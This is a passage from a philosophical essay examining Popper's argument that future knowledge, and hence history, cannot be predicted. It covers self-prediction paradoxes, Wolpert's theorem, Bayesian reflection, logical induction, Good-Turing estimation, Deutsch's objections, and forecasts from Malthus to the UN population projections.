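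Michael Scriven, a philosopher of science, removed the need to reveal the forecast. In a 1965 paper he imagined a person who has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, works out the forecast, and does the opposite. Scriven took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. David Lewis and his co-author Richardson replied the next year that whether the person can be predicted depends on who has time to finish, since each side has to calculate what the other is calculating. Scriven's version brings back the first obstacle, which the two buttons had avoided. The argument also isn't specific to humans, because a computer can easily do the opposite of what it receives, as P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans pointed out in 1970.

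Rummens and Cuypers explained the box by distinguishing between predictions made inside the world and predictions made outside it. Let U₀ be the initial state of a deterministic world. The laws of nature determine what the predictor inside it will print, P = g(U₀), and what the box will do, A = h(U₀). If we also require that P = A, we have three equations in two unknowns, P and A, which may have no solution. An observer outside the world makes a forecast, P*, that doesn't affect anything in it. P* is a third unknown, so she can always set P* = A.

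The box follows strict laws throughout, and the outside observer can calculate everything it does. This undercuts Popper's larger conclusion that the world must be undetermined if it cannot be predicted from within.

Victor Gijsbers has challenged this distinction. As Takács reports the dispute, Gijsbers argues that it makes no difference whether the observer has a body. If she reaches her forecast by a procedure that a machine inside the world can also carry out, the machine can compute her prediction and do something else. He traces the paradox to the halting problem. Rummens answered in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents, but Takács sides with Gijsbers.

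Gijsbers seems right about questions with no time limit, such as whether a machine will ever stop. The lamp at noon is different because, if the world moves in definite steps, an outside observer can run a copy of it up to noon, even if that takes a thousand years. The box can't wait for the result of such a long calculation, because it has to light a lamp at noon.

Ismael asks how a deterministic world can contain such a box. If the present fixes the future, a machine that had complete information about the present would also have information about the future, and could pass it to a device that would then prevent that future. This resembles the puzzle of the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. She answers that nothing inside the world can have complete information about the present. In Newton's physics, however many facts a machine has collected, some further object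 could always change the outcome, so the machine would also need the information that nothing else exists. Relativity sets a stricter limit. To calculate exactly what will happen here in a year's time, we would need to know what is happening now everywhere within a light year, and light from the edge of that region takes the whole year to reach us.

This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist inside the world, but the box example doesn't depend on it. Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor unlimited information, and it still presses the wrong button. The same would happen in a small simulated world if the programmer gave the predictor a full description of the starting state.

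Ismael also points out that anyone can predict the box correctly if somebody else is feeding it the forecasts. The difficulty arises only for a predictor whose own forecast is among the causes of the event. She also doesn't think the difficulty is mainly a matter of computing speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd had suggested that people feel free because there is generally no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to let them decide. Ismael replies that a quicker method wouldn't change much, because a person could look at the result and then do something else.

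In some cases the effect works in the predictor's favour. If we ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. A waiter needs evidence to predict what a customer will order, but the customer can settle the question by choosing.

### Wolpert's theorem

The box may seem contrived, which raises the question of whether ordinary computers run into the same limit. The most general answer comes from *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), by Wolpert, a researcher at NASA. He defines a computer very loosely, as a way of reading an input and an output off the history of the universe, where the output consists of a question and an answer to it. A laptop fits this definition, and so does a person with a notebook. He calls two computers distinguishable if any input to one can occur together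 with any input to the other, so that setting up the first doesn't restrict how we set up the second.

Wolpert proved that two distinguishable computers cannot both predict each other without error. Suppose computers A and B give answers a and b, each either 0 or 1. If A can predict B's answer, some input makes A output the same answer as B, so a = b. If B can predict A's answer, some input makes B output the opposite of A's answer, so b = 1 − a. Because the computers are distinguishable, both inputs can occur together, which would require a = 1 − a. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, so at least one of the computers must be wrong.

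The proof does not depend on the computers' speed or memory, so the result holds even if they are infinitely fast. It also holds if they have no contact after the start, and even if somebody has put the correct answer into the input. The proof does not depend on the order of events in time either, so the same reasoning applies to records of the past, and Wolpert concludes that no memory is infallible.

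His second result is about which questions can be asked. Suppose that every yes-or-no question about either computer's output can be put to the other, and that Bob can handle ten questions. His output names the question, so it can take at least ten forms, and there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 yes-or-no questions about which form it will take. Ann must be able to handle all of them. Her output also names the question, so there are at least 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no questions about it, but Bob can handle only ten. So for any two computers, there are yes-or-no questions about the output of one that cannot be put to the other.

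Popper had claimed that his proof also covered whole societies of interacting predictors. Wolpert's theorem supports part of this claim, because it rules out a society with two distinguishable members who each predict the other perfectly. However, he constructs cases in which one computer predicts a second perfectly, and others in which a third predicts both. The theorem therefore does not rule out a society in which one member predicts all the others perfectly.

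The theorem doesn't apply directly to a computer predicting itself, because a computer cannot receive two different inputs at once and so is not distinguishable from itself. Wolpert therefore considers a copy. If the universe could contain a second machine just like the first, there is some question about the copy for which no input guarantees that the original will answer correctly. The theorem establishes only that at least one such question exists, not how often the machine would be wrong in practice or whether anyone would care about the question.

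### A theorem about novelty

The proofs so far have not involved new ideas. The economists Devereaux and Koppl (2024) try to include them in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*. They object to standard economic models, in which people have a complete list of possible states of the world and only need to learn which one they are in. They study open-ended systems, which keep producing new possibilities without limit. A new possibility may only change a number in an existing model, as when an investor becomes more cautious, or it may require a new element in the model. They care most about cases of "emergence", where people have to replace the theory behind the model.

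Their main result is that no one inside such a system can believe every true statement and no false ones. They also conclude that common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, is in general impossible. They find that people can agree to disagree. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann had shown that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge.

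Devereaux and Koppl come close to assuming their main result. They start from systems that keep producing novelty, in which people must continually revise their theories, and they define emergence as something that existing theory cannot explain. If every theory will eventually fail to explain something, then no theory contains the whole truth. Their conclusions about common knowledge and disagreement go somewhat further but rest on the same starting point. Gordon's complaint about Popper, that a definition cannot show that anything is left to discover, applies more strongly here. Evidence is needed to determine whether an economy or a science really is open-ended in this sense.

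Even if we grant the assumption, the result shows only that no one can believe every truth and no falsehoods. A person who falls short of that could still correctly predict the next ten inventions.

### What the proofs leave open

The light box has no theories and learns nothing, and it would still make its predictor's forecast wrong in a world where science had stopped. The proofs about self-prediction are therefore not specifically about new knowledge, although Popper wanted them to support a premise about the growth of knowledge. For all these proofs show, a society might foresee every theory it will ever adopt, even if it could not predict which lamp will light at noon.

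Ruling that out requires the separate argument that anyone who can foresee a theory in full already has it. Popper discusses the prediction of theoretical knowledge in section 21 of *The Open Universe*, just before the impossibility of self-prediction. The earlier topic matters more for his case against historicism. A single unpredictable lamp refutes scientific determinism as he defined it, but it doesn't refute Marxism, because Marxists never claimed to predict events of that kind.

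The proofs also require the predictor to be complete, exact and on time in every case. A machine can often succeed when the standard is lower. The traffic-light controller can print next month's timetable, although it can't list every detail of its own memory at the time. A computer that is copying files can display "about four minutes left", and displaying the message takes so little work that it hardly affects the result. A machine could also record how often it has failed and use that to estimate its chances next time.

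A forecast can't defeat itself if it stays hidden. If an engineer works out which lamp the box will light and keeps the answer in a drawer, the box can't react to it. But she can't do much with the forecast while it stays there. If a government plans next year's budget around a secret forecast, people may guess the forecast from the budget. Whether that makes the forecast wrong depends on how they react, and people seldom set out to do the exact opposite of a forecast they have read.

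## Can we assign probabilities to discoveries we cannot yet describe?

A forecaster who cannot calculate what she will discover may still be able to assign it a probability. How well she can do this depends on what she lacks. If she knows the possible answers and only needs evidence, ordinary probability theory is enough. If she has all the evidence but hasn't finished the calculation, the theory has to be modified. If nobody has thought of the answer yet, there are useful partial methods but no agreed one.

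### When the possible answers are known

Suppose the chemist looking for a malaria drug gives a probability of 0.30 to the statement that her compound kills the parasite. Tomorrow she will run a test that comes out positive for 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 compounds like hers, 300 would work, and 240 of these would test positive. So would 70 of the 700 that don't work. A positive result, which has a probability of 0.31, would therefore raise her probability to 240/310, or about 0.77. A negative result, which has a probability of 0.69, would lower it to 60/690, or about 0.09. If we weight each of these by its chance of happening, the average is

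0.31 × (240/310) + 0.69 × (60/690) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

which is where she started. The same holds for any hypothesis H and any evidence E, because

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. So if a person updates by Bayes' rule, as the chemist does here, her expected future belief always equals her present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. One of his examples comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman ran away, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her there. But if both possible observations would make someone more confident, the average would be higher than the starting point, which is impossible.

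The chemist can predict that her confidence will probably fall, since a negative result has a 69 per cent chance. But it would fall by only about 0.21, while a positive result would raise it by about 0.47. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so her expected change in confidence is zero.

The chemist can, however, predict how much she will learn on average, even though she can't predict the result. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as her uncertainty shrinks. Uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), which is zero when she is certain and highest at p = 0.5. Movement is measured by the square of the change in p. The chemist's uncertainty today is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. After the test it will average about 0.109, so she expects to lose about 0.101. Her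 expected movement is 0.31 × 0.474² + 0.69 × 0.213², which is also about 0.101.

The derivation about tomorrow's knowledge is the extreme case of the probabilistic rule. If the chemist is certain that she will give the statement a probability of 1 tomorrow, the average of her possible future beliefs is 1, so her probability today is also 1. The rule also covers the much more common situation in which she is unsure what she will believe tomorrow.

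### Trusting one's later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a more general rule, which he called reflection. Let Cr₀(A) be a person's credence in A today, meaning how strongly she believes it on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Cr₁(A) be her credence at some later time. Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under this rule, a person's degree of belief in A, on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, should be r. She then treats her later self as an expert. Briggs (2009) sets out van Fraassen's argument for the rule in *Distorted Reflection* and explains where the argument goes wrong.

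The argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the chemist thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will be 80 per cent confident in A. She also thinks now that, if she does become that confident, A is only 60 per cent likely to be true. A bookmaker offers her two deals today. In the first, he will buy a ticket from her for $60 that pays him $100 if A is true, but only if she reaches 80 per cent. In the second, he bets her $10, at even odds, that she won't reach it. If she does, he loses the $10 but sells the ticket back to her for $80, which she by then thinks is a fair price, so he is $10 ahead. If she doesn't, he wins the $10, so she loses $10 either way.

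Yet in some cases people clearly should not follow the rule. Briggs describes an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. A man who knows he is about to take it knows what he will soon believe, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. The rule also fails when people expect to forget something. A woman eating spaghetti tonight should trust her eyes, even if she knows that she will eventually forget the meal and then put the chance that it was spaghetti at 10 per cent, because that is how often she eats it.

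Briggs concludes that reflection binds only people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

where D is the average amount by which r will be too high. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. When he reports heads, he will be right 95 per cent of the time, because half of his guesses come out right. You will then be 100 per cent sure, so D is 0.05, and the right credence now, on the supposition that he will convince you of heads, is 0.95.

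The philosopher Luc Bovens gives the counterexample closest to research. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. It seems that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, since expecting evidence is different from having it. Briggs argues instead that if she really expects true evidence that isn't misleading, and expects to respond to it sensibly, she should already have doubts. This seems right, because what happened to similar discoveries is evidence about hers.

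These results depend on two conditions that discoveries often fail to meet. Briggs assumes that a person can list the things she might learn, exactly one of which she will learn, but she cannot list evidence that she lacks the concepts to describe. Spohn (2023) restricts reflection to statements about the empirical world, because he thinks that the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic, need an entirely different treatment.

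### Answers that logic has already fixed

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of every theorem as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π could sensibly give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7, but the theory allows only 0 or 1. By the same standard, the only rational probability for the Riemann hypothesis has been either 0 or 1 since it was proposed in 1859, although nobody has yet proved or disproved it.

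In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed a theory for reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. They imagine a stock market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds a few theorems to a public list. The reasoner has to set good prices for sentences long before they are proved or disproved.

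Each trader is a computer program that searches for mistakes in the prices. It must compute its orders for day n in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader that buys one share a day will make 50 cents on every purchase once the sentence is on the list. A trader can also profit without interpreting the sentences. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40 cents, it can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of a dollar.

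A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems do not yet rule out. They call a market a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and they prove that a computer program can produce one.

The program combines the possible traders into one, giving each a limited budget and less weight to those further down its list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. Without that requirement, a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy it at any price under 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50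 cents or more, because it would be false.

This sentence is like the box that always lights the lamp its predictor did not name, except that a price can fall between the two answers. If the market prices one such sentence every day, the price approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it is on. So the proofs against exact self-prediction do not rule out sensible probabilities about oneself.

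From the criterion alone, Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of results. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, one for each day, their prices on those days approach $1, even if the proofs take far longer to arrive. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n. Their results about later beliefs apply to any efficiently generated series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let Pₙ be the price on day n, Eₙ the expectation on day n, and f(n) some later day. Then

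Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to nothing as n grows. This is conservation of expected evidence for a reasoner whose opinions change through thinking as well as through observation. The market analogy makes it plausible, because if prices were going to rise in a way that an efficient trader could foresee, the trader could buy now and sell later.

They also prove something close to reflection. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that φ will later have a probability above 95 per cent, then on that supposition it gives φ a probability of at least 95 per cent now, even if φ looks unlikely at present. They had to word the theorem carefully because some sentences are about the inductor's later probabilities. Take the sentence "my probability next month will be below 50 per cent", where "my" refers to the sentence itself. On the supposition that its probability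 next month is 50 per cent or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor rightly gives it a probability close to zero.

This gives occurrence forecasts in mathematics a sound basis. The process of deduction is itself a program, so the sentence "a proof of φ will be on the list by day 1,000" can be assigned a probability. A content forecast can be assigned one too, since for any given text there is a sentence stating that it proves φ. But until a forecaster has the proof, she can only bet that some text will prove φ, without knowing which.

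The algorithm is not a practical forecasting tool. Garrabrant and four colleagues wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), describes the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". Its guarantees also concern the long run, so the probability it assigns to a particular conjecture on a particular day may not be accurate.

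There is also no program that can calculate in general how long the wait will be. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence, a deadline by which the sentence's price would pass 99 cents if the sentence were provable, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price would stay below some level short of $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But an argument closely related to Turing's on the halting problem shows that no program can decide provability in general, so no program can give these deadlines.

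The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the questions that matter most, as a research team would have to, and its language is fixed from the start. This is a fairly mild restriction in mathematics, because the language of set theory can already express concepts that no mathematician has defined. It is more serious for the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam, and the algorithm would then learn patterns in the video. But somebody has to choose those basic sentences, and if no combination of them expresses what a new theory is about, the algorithm cannot assign that theory a probability.

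### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 38 seconds of arc per century. Later astronomers corrected the figure to 43. To explain this, astronomers suggested an unseen planet (Vulcan), a ring of small bodies, or a slightly flattened sun. One proposed a small change to Newton's law of gravity. The right explanation was general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and which nobody in 1859 could have included among the possible explanations.

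Unawareness means never having thought of a possibility and so never having assigned it a probability, which is different from assigning it zero. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's existing probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An astronomer who had divided 100 per cent of her probability among the explanations she knew would have had none left for Einstein's.

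The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". Our astronomer might give 50 per cent to unseen matter near the sun, 20 per cent to a flattened sun, 10 per cent to a change in Newton's law and 20 per cent to something else. These probabilities add up to 100 per cent, but to update them on new evidence she needs to know how likely that evidence is under each hypothesis. She can estimate how often a planet like Vulcan should cross the face of the sun, but she has no way to estimate how likely any observation is under "something else" without knowing what that explanation is.

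The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists should sidestep this by comparing only the hypotheses they can state. For two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

and the catch-all has dropped out. After years without a confirmed sighting of Vulcan, the astronomer can work out how much ground it has lost to the flattened sun. She still can't tell whether its probability is now 30 per cent or 3, because she doesn't know how much has gone to the catch-all. Salmon's method ranks the known theories but cannot show whether the best of them is any good.

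In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when somebody finally states the missing theory. Under this rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old possibilities stay in the same ratio to one another. Suppose an astronomer gives three explanations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, then hears of a fourth and gives it 20 per cent. The first three shrink to 40, 24 and 16 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3 to 2. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence eliminates some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new explanation should get, which is usually what a forecaster would most like to know.

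The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the proportions can change. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You have observed nothing new, yet the affair should now seem less probable relative to friendship than it did before, because the visit is now weaker evidence for it. A new scientific theory can have the same effect when it explains an observation that had seemed to support one old theory over another. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a reasonable default that has exceptions.

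Steele and Stefánsson also consider people who expect their awareness to grow. They cannot say what they will think of, but they often know where surprises are likely. A biologist on her first visit to a rainforest expects to find insects she has never imagined, while a chess player doesn't expect to see a new piece. Steele and Stefánsson extend the reflection principle to this case in their book *Beyond Uncertainty*. If a person expects to respond reasonably to whatever new possibilities arise, her credence today in a statement she already understands should match the credence she expects to have afterwards, on average.

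An engineer thinks a project will probably finish on time. Problems she had never considered delayed most earlier projects, so she should lower her confidence now, even though she can't name the next such problem. Similarly, someone who expects a new kind of explanation for Mercury's orbit can doubt that the planet Vulcan exists before hearing the explanation. Neither of them can assign a probability to the specific problem or explanation, because they can't yet describe it.

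### Estimating the unseen from the seen

The size of the catch-all need not always be a guess. During the Second World War, Alan Turing worked on German ciphers with the statistician I. J. Good, and they needed to estimate how often items would turn up that had not appeared in their samples. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic formula to Turing:

P(the next item is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

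The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be of a new kind is n₁/N, where N is the number of items seen so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a naturalist has caught 200 moths and 30 species have turned up only once, the estimated chance that her next moth belongs to a species she hasn't caught before is 30/200, or 15 per cent.

This works because, if the moths arrived in random order, each of the 200 was equally likely to arrive last. The last moth would have belonged to a new species only if no other moth in the collection shared its species, which is true of 30 moths. The chance that the last moth would be new was therefore 15 per cent, and the chance is almost the same for the next one. The naturalist doesn't need to know how many species exist or what the undiscovered ones look like.

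Good and the statistician G. H. Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to longer forecasts. Its best-known application is to the butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet caught during two years in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. To estimate how many new species he would have found in another two years, we add and subtract these numbers in turn:

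118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

This is a magnitude forecast about butterflies that Corbet had never seen. It becomes unreliable over periods much longer than the original sampling period, because later terms in the sum then grow very fast and small chance variations in the data can dominate the result.

Nicholas Rescher objected that nobody can estimate how much knowledge remains undiscovered without knowing how much there is in total. The Good-Turing estimate does not require that total, but it does require a random sample, with each item drawn independently from a population that stays the same. The naturalist's 15 per cent estimate no longer applies if she moves her traps from a wood to a marsh, and it is a poor guide to October if she caught all 200 moths in July.

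Scientific discoveries break this condition more thoroughly. Researchers usually look where they expect to find things and tend to find the easy ones first, so the past rate of novelty may overstate the future rate. A new instrument can make the past rate an underestimate instead. If a biologist in 1600 had seen every known local animal many times, she would have seen no kind exactly once, and the formula would have put her chance of finding a new one at zero. Later that century, people using microscopes found living things in pond water. Ideas are also harder to count than moths. It is unclear whether general relativity is one new kind of thing or several, and n₁ depends on the answer.

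The method therefore suits discoveries that keep coming from a stable source, such as new species from one forest or new types of error in one large program. It is least useful for a discovery that changes the way people search.

### Deutsch's denial

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, is one of Popper's best-known living followers. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, an online discussion of a talk he gave to the Oxford Transhumanists, summarises his view that we cannot apply expected utility to the future. Applying it would mean judging an action by the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Deutsch argues that we don't know the outcomes, the steps that will lead to them or the options people will have, because all of these depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. He concludes that using probability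 here is invalid. On this view, better evidence would not bring us closer to the correct probability, because there isn't one.

Vaden Masrani, whose blog is cited earlier as vmasrani, made a related argument that the set of possible futures is infinite and that expected values over it are therefore undefined. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, he quotes two critics who think this proves too much. Max Daniel objected that it would prevent him from assigning probabilities to the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day. Elliott Thornley pointed out that there are infinitely many ways to roll a die, since somebody might shout any number while it is in the air, but the chance that it lands on 1 is still one in six.

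Masrani replies that probabilities are tools, which we may use when they help. They help with dice and party guests because we have physical theories or plenty of data. For the distant future of human society, he says, we have no data, and Popper's argument shows that we can have no such theory either. This position is more moderate and more defensible than Deutsch's, because it rejects probabilities only where nothing supports the numbers, rather than for everything that depends on new knowledge. It would allow them for Corbet's butterflies, for example.

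The strongest reply to Deutsch builds on Thornley's die. To assign a probability, we need a question with a clear answer, but not a list of all the ways that answer could come about. For example, someone might forecast that by 2040 there will be a man-made material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. That forecast is either true or false in every possible future, including futures with physics that we could not understand today. Unknown ideas make it hard to decide whether the probability should be 10 per cent or 60, but true and false still cover every outcome.

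The online discussion of Deutsch's talk adds an example from chess. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program would play at least as well as the program. An ordinary player can't predict every move, but she can be nearly certain that the program will beat her, even though the outcome depends entirely on ideas she lacks. So an outcome can have a sensible probability even when it depends on unforeseeable ideas.

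Deutsch could answer that chess has fixed rules, three possible results and a huge record of past games, while science has nothing of the kind. That is true, but the difference is in how much evidence we have. The search for better superconductors has a record of more than a century, which is a much worse guide than a chess program's results but still a useful one. We can find out how good such guides are by comparing forecasters' probabilities with what happened.

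His own position also seems to depend on probabilities. In the talk he apparently argued that attempts to predict the future are biased in a particular direction. A question raised in the discussion is how anyone could know this if the future is unknowable. If he does know it, forecasters can correct for the bias, much as Briggs subtracts D.

Part of Deutsch's complaint still holds, because a single figure such as 30 per cent can look the same whether it rests on a thousand trials or on a hunch. Some theorists therefore use a range of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that, when several probabilities seem reasonable, people should judge each option by the probability that makes it look worst. A company unsure whether the chance of the new superconductor is 5 or 60 per cent would use 5 per cent when deciding whether to build a factory for it,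 and 60 per cent when deciding whether to open a copper mine that the discovery would make worthless.

*Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a blog post replying to Masrani, objects that rules of this kind can lead people to avoid useful information. It defends the simpler approach of averaging the uncertain probabilities. If 5 and 60 per cent seem equally reasonable, the company should bet as though the chance were 32.5 per cent, but remember how far apart the two figures are, because one good experiment might move its estimate most of the way to either.

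## If new ideas cannot be foreseen, can the future they shape be forecast?

In the third step of his argument, Popper infers that the future course of history is unpredictable because the future growth of knowledge is. But unforeseeable events can shape one feature of a thing without affecting another. A newspaper editor cannot foresee the news that will fill most of tomorrow's paper, but she knows how many pages the paper will have.

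Gordon applies this point to Marxism in Mises Wire. Even if Popper is right that we can't know all the important developments of the future, we might know some of them, and one might be that capitalism is doomed. Gordon adds that Popper's followers have an obvious reply, but leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. The reply is presumably that a discovery might change any outcome, so no outcome is safe to predict. Popper's wording supports this reply, because he ruled out predicting historical developments to the extent that new knowledge "may" influence them, and it is hard to think of a social development that no conceivable discovery could affect. But if the mere possibility of influence were enough, Popper could not have kept his exemption for economists, because a discovery might also upset a forecast of what a tax cut will do next year.

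What matters is how likely such a discovery is and how much difference it would make. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 90 per cent chance as long as nobody makes a relevant discovery of a kind she hasn't thought of. Let u be the chance that somebody does. She has no idea how likely the outcome would be after such a discovery, so that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Her overall probability then lies between

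0.9 × (1 − u) and 0.9 × (1 − u) + u

If u is 0.1, the range runs from 0.81 to 0.91, and she still has a useful forecast. If u is 0.6, it runs from 0.36 to 0.96, and she knows very little. People can discover more in a century than in a year, so u usually grows with the length of the forecast. She has to guess u and may guess badly. But Popper's conclusion holds only where u is large and she has no reason to think the outcome would survive most surprises.

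### Malthus and the United Nations

Malthus's forecast failed largely because it depended on what farmers and chemists would learn. In 1798 he reasoned that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in the same time. If the two start out equal, their ratio after 225 years is 512 to 10. He expected hunger, disease and vice to prevent such a gap by keeping the population down to what the land could feed. But the world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and the average person eats better than before. One reason is that in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. By common estimates, fertiliser made from this ammonia now helps feed nearly half of humanity.

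The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a similar forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicting enormous famines in the 1970s. According to vmasrani, critics including the economist Julian Simon objected that Ehrlich had assumed exponential population growth and no technological or social progress.

Other forecasters did much better with the same subject. In 1958, when the world had just under 3 billion people, United Nations demographers projected that it would have about 6.3 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The demographers could not have known about the short-stemmed wheat and rice that multiplied harvests in Asia from the 1960s. The contraceptive pill, which first went on sale for birth control in 1960, was still in trials. These ideas greatly affected how many people were born and how many survived, yet the total was within about 3 per cent of the forecast.

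The demographers had some advantages. Many of the next generation's parents were already alive, and errors for individual countries tend to offset one another in a world total. Malthus had also set a ceiling on what anyone could learn about growing food, whereas the demographers' magnitude forecast assumed, in effect, that farmers and doctors would find some way to keep people alive, without saying what it would be. A nuclear war could still have ruined the forecast. Its success doesn't show that such forecasts usually work, but it is enough to show that Popper's third step is invalid as he stated it, since the forecast came close even though unforeseen knowledge strongly influenced the outcome.

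### Does society choose its ideas?

Marcuse raised a deeper objection when he reviewed Popper in Partisan Review (1959). He agreed that knowledge has strongly influenced history, but added that history has also shaped knowledge. A discovery changes society only once society accepts it, and society accepts it only if it suits existing needs and abilities. Historians can observe those needs and abilities as tendencies and project them forward. In the first century, for example, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball spun by steam. It remained a curiosity, and steam began to transform industry only when eighteenth-century mine owners needed pumps and had coal to burn.

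This explains why a forecaster can often ignore discoveries that nobody has a use for. It works less well for discoveries that create their own demand. Nobody needed a defence against nuclear missiles until physicists discovered how to split the atom. Marcuse also accepted that historical prediction only projects tendencies, and Popper replied that tendencies stop.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the growth of knowledge part of Marxist theory. On his reading, as Macdonald explains in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), Marx claimed that under normal conditions societies tend to develop their productive forces. A meteor that destroyed all human society would not refute the theory, because conditions would not be normal. Productive forces include technical knowledge, so Cohen's Marx can expect knowledge to grow without knowing which inventions will come, just as a doctor can expect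 a child to grow without knowing what the child will eat. This version largely escapes Popper's argument, but only by becoming vaguer. Unless Marxists say beforehand which conditions count as normal, they can dismiss any event that contradicts the theory as abnormal.

The type of future knowledge also matters, as Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger emphasise in a 1975 defence of social prediction that Macdonald cites. A new theorem about prime numbers will probably not affect the birth rate, but a new contraceptive may. A forecaster who can say which types of discovery would matter to her forecast can at least look for signs of them.

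Sometimes the forecast is itself the new knowledge. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's books, learn what was supposed to destroy them, and act to prevent it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, did something like this in the 1880s when he introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. McDonough goes too far in concluding that Marx ensured his predictions would fail by publishing his theory, because employers might have read the books and done nothing, or too little. A forecaster can also allow for such reactions, as a pollster can allow for voters who read polls, but Marx mistakenly left them out.

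Some philosophers think Popper's criticism does not apply to Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse laws with trends, and that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Daniel Little, in *Revisiting Popper* (2009), also thinks Popper misrepresented Marx, whose account of capitalism mixes sociology, economics, history and the study of institutions. Marx did, however, write that he was looking for capitalism's laws of motion. Little agrees with Popper's general point that sociology and economics cannot supply theories that predict large historical changes. One can accept this point without accepting Popper's logic, because social theorists have tried for two centuries to produce such a theory and have not succeeded.

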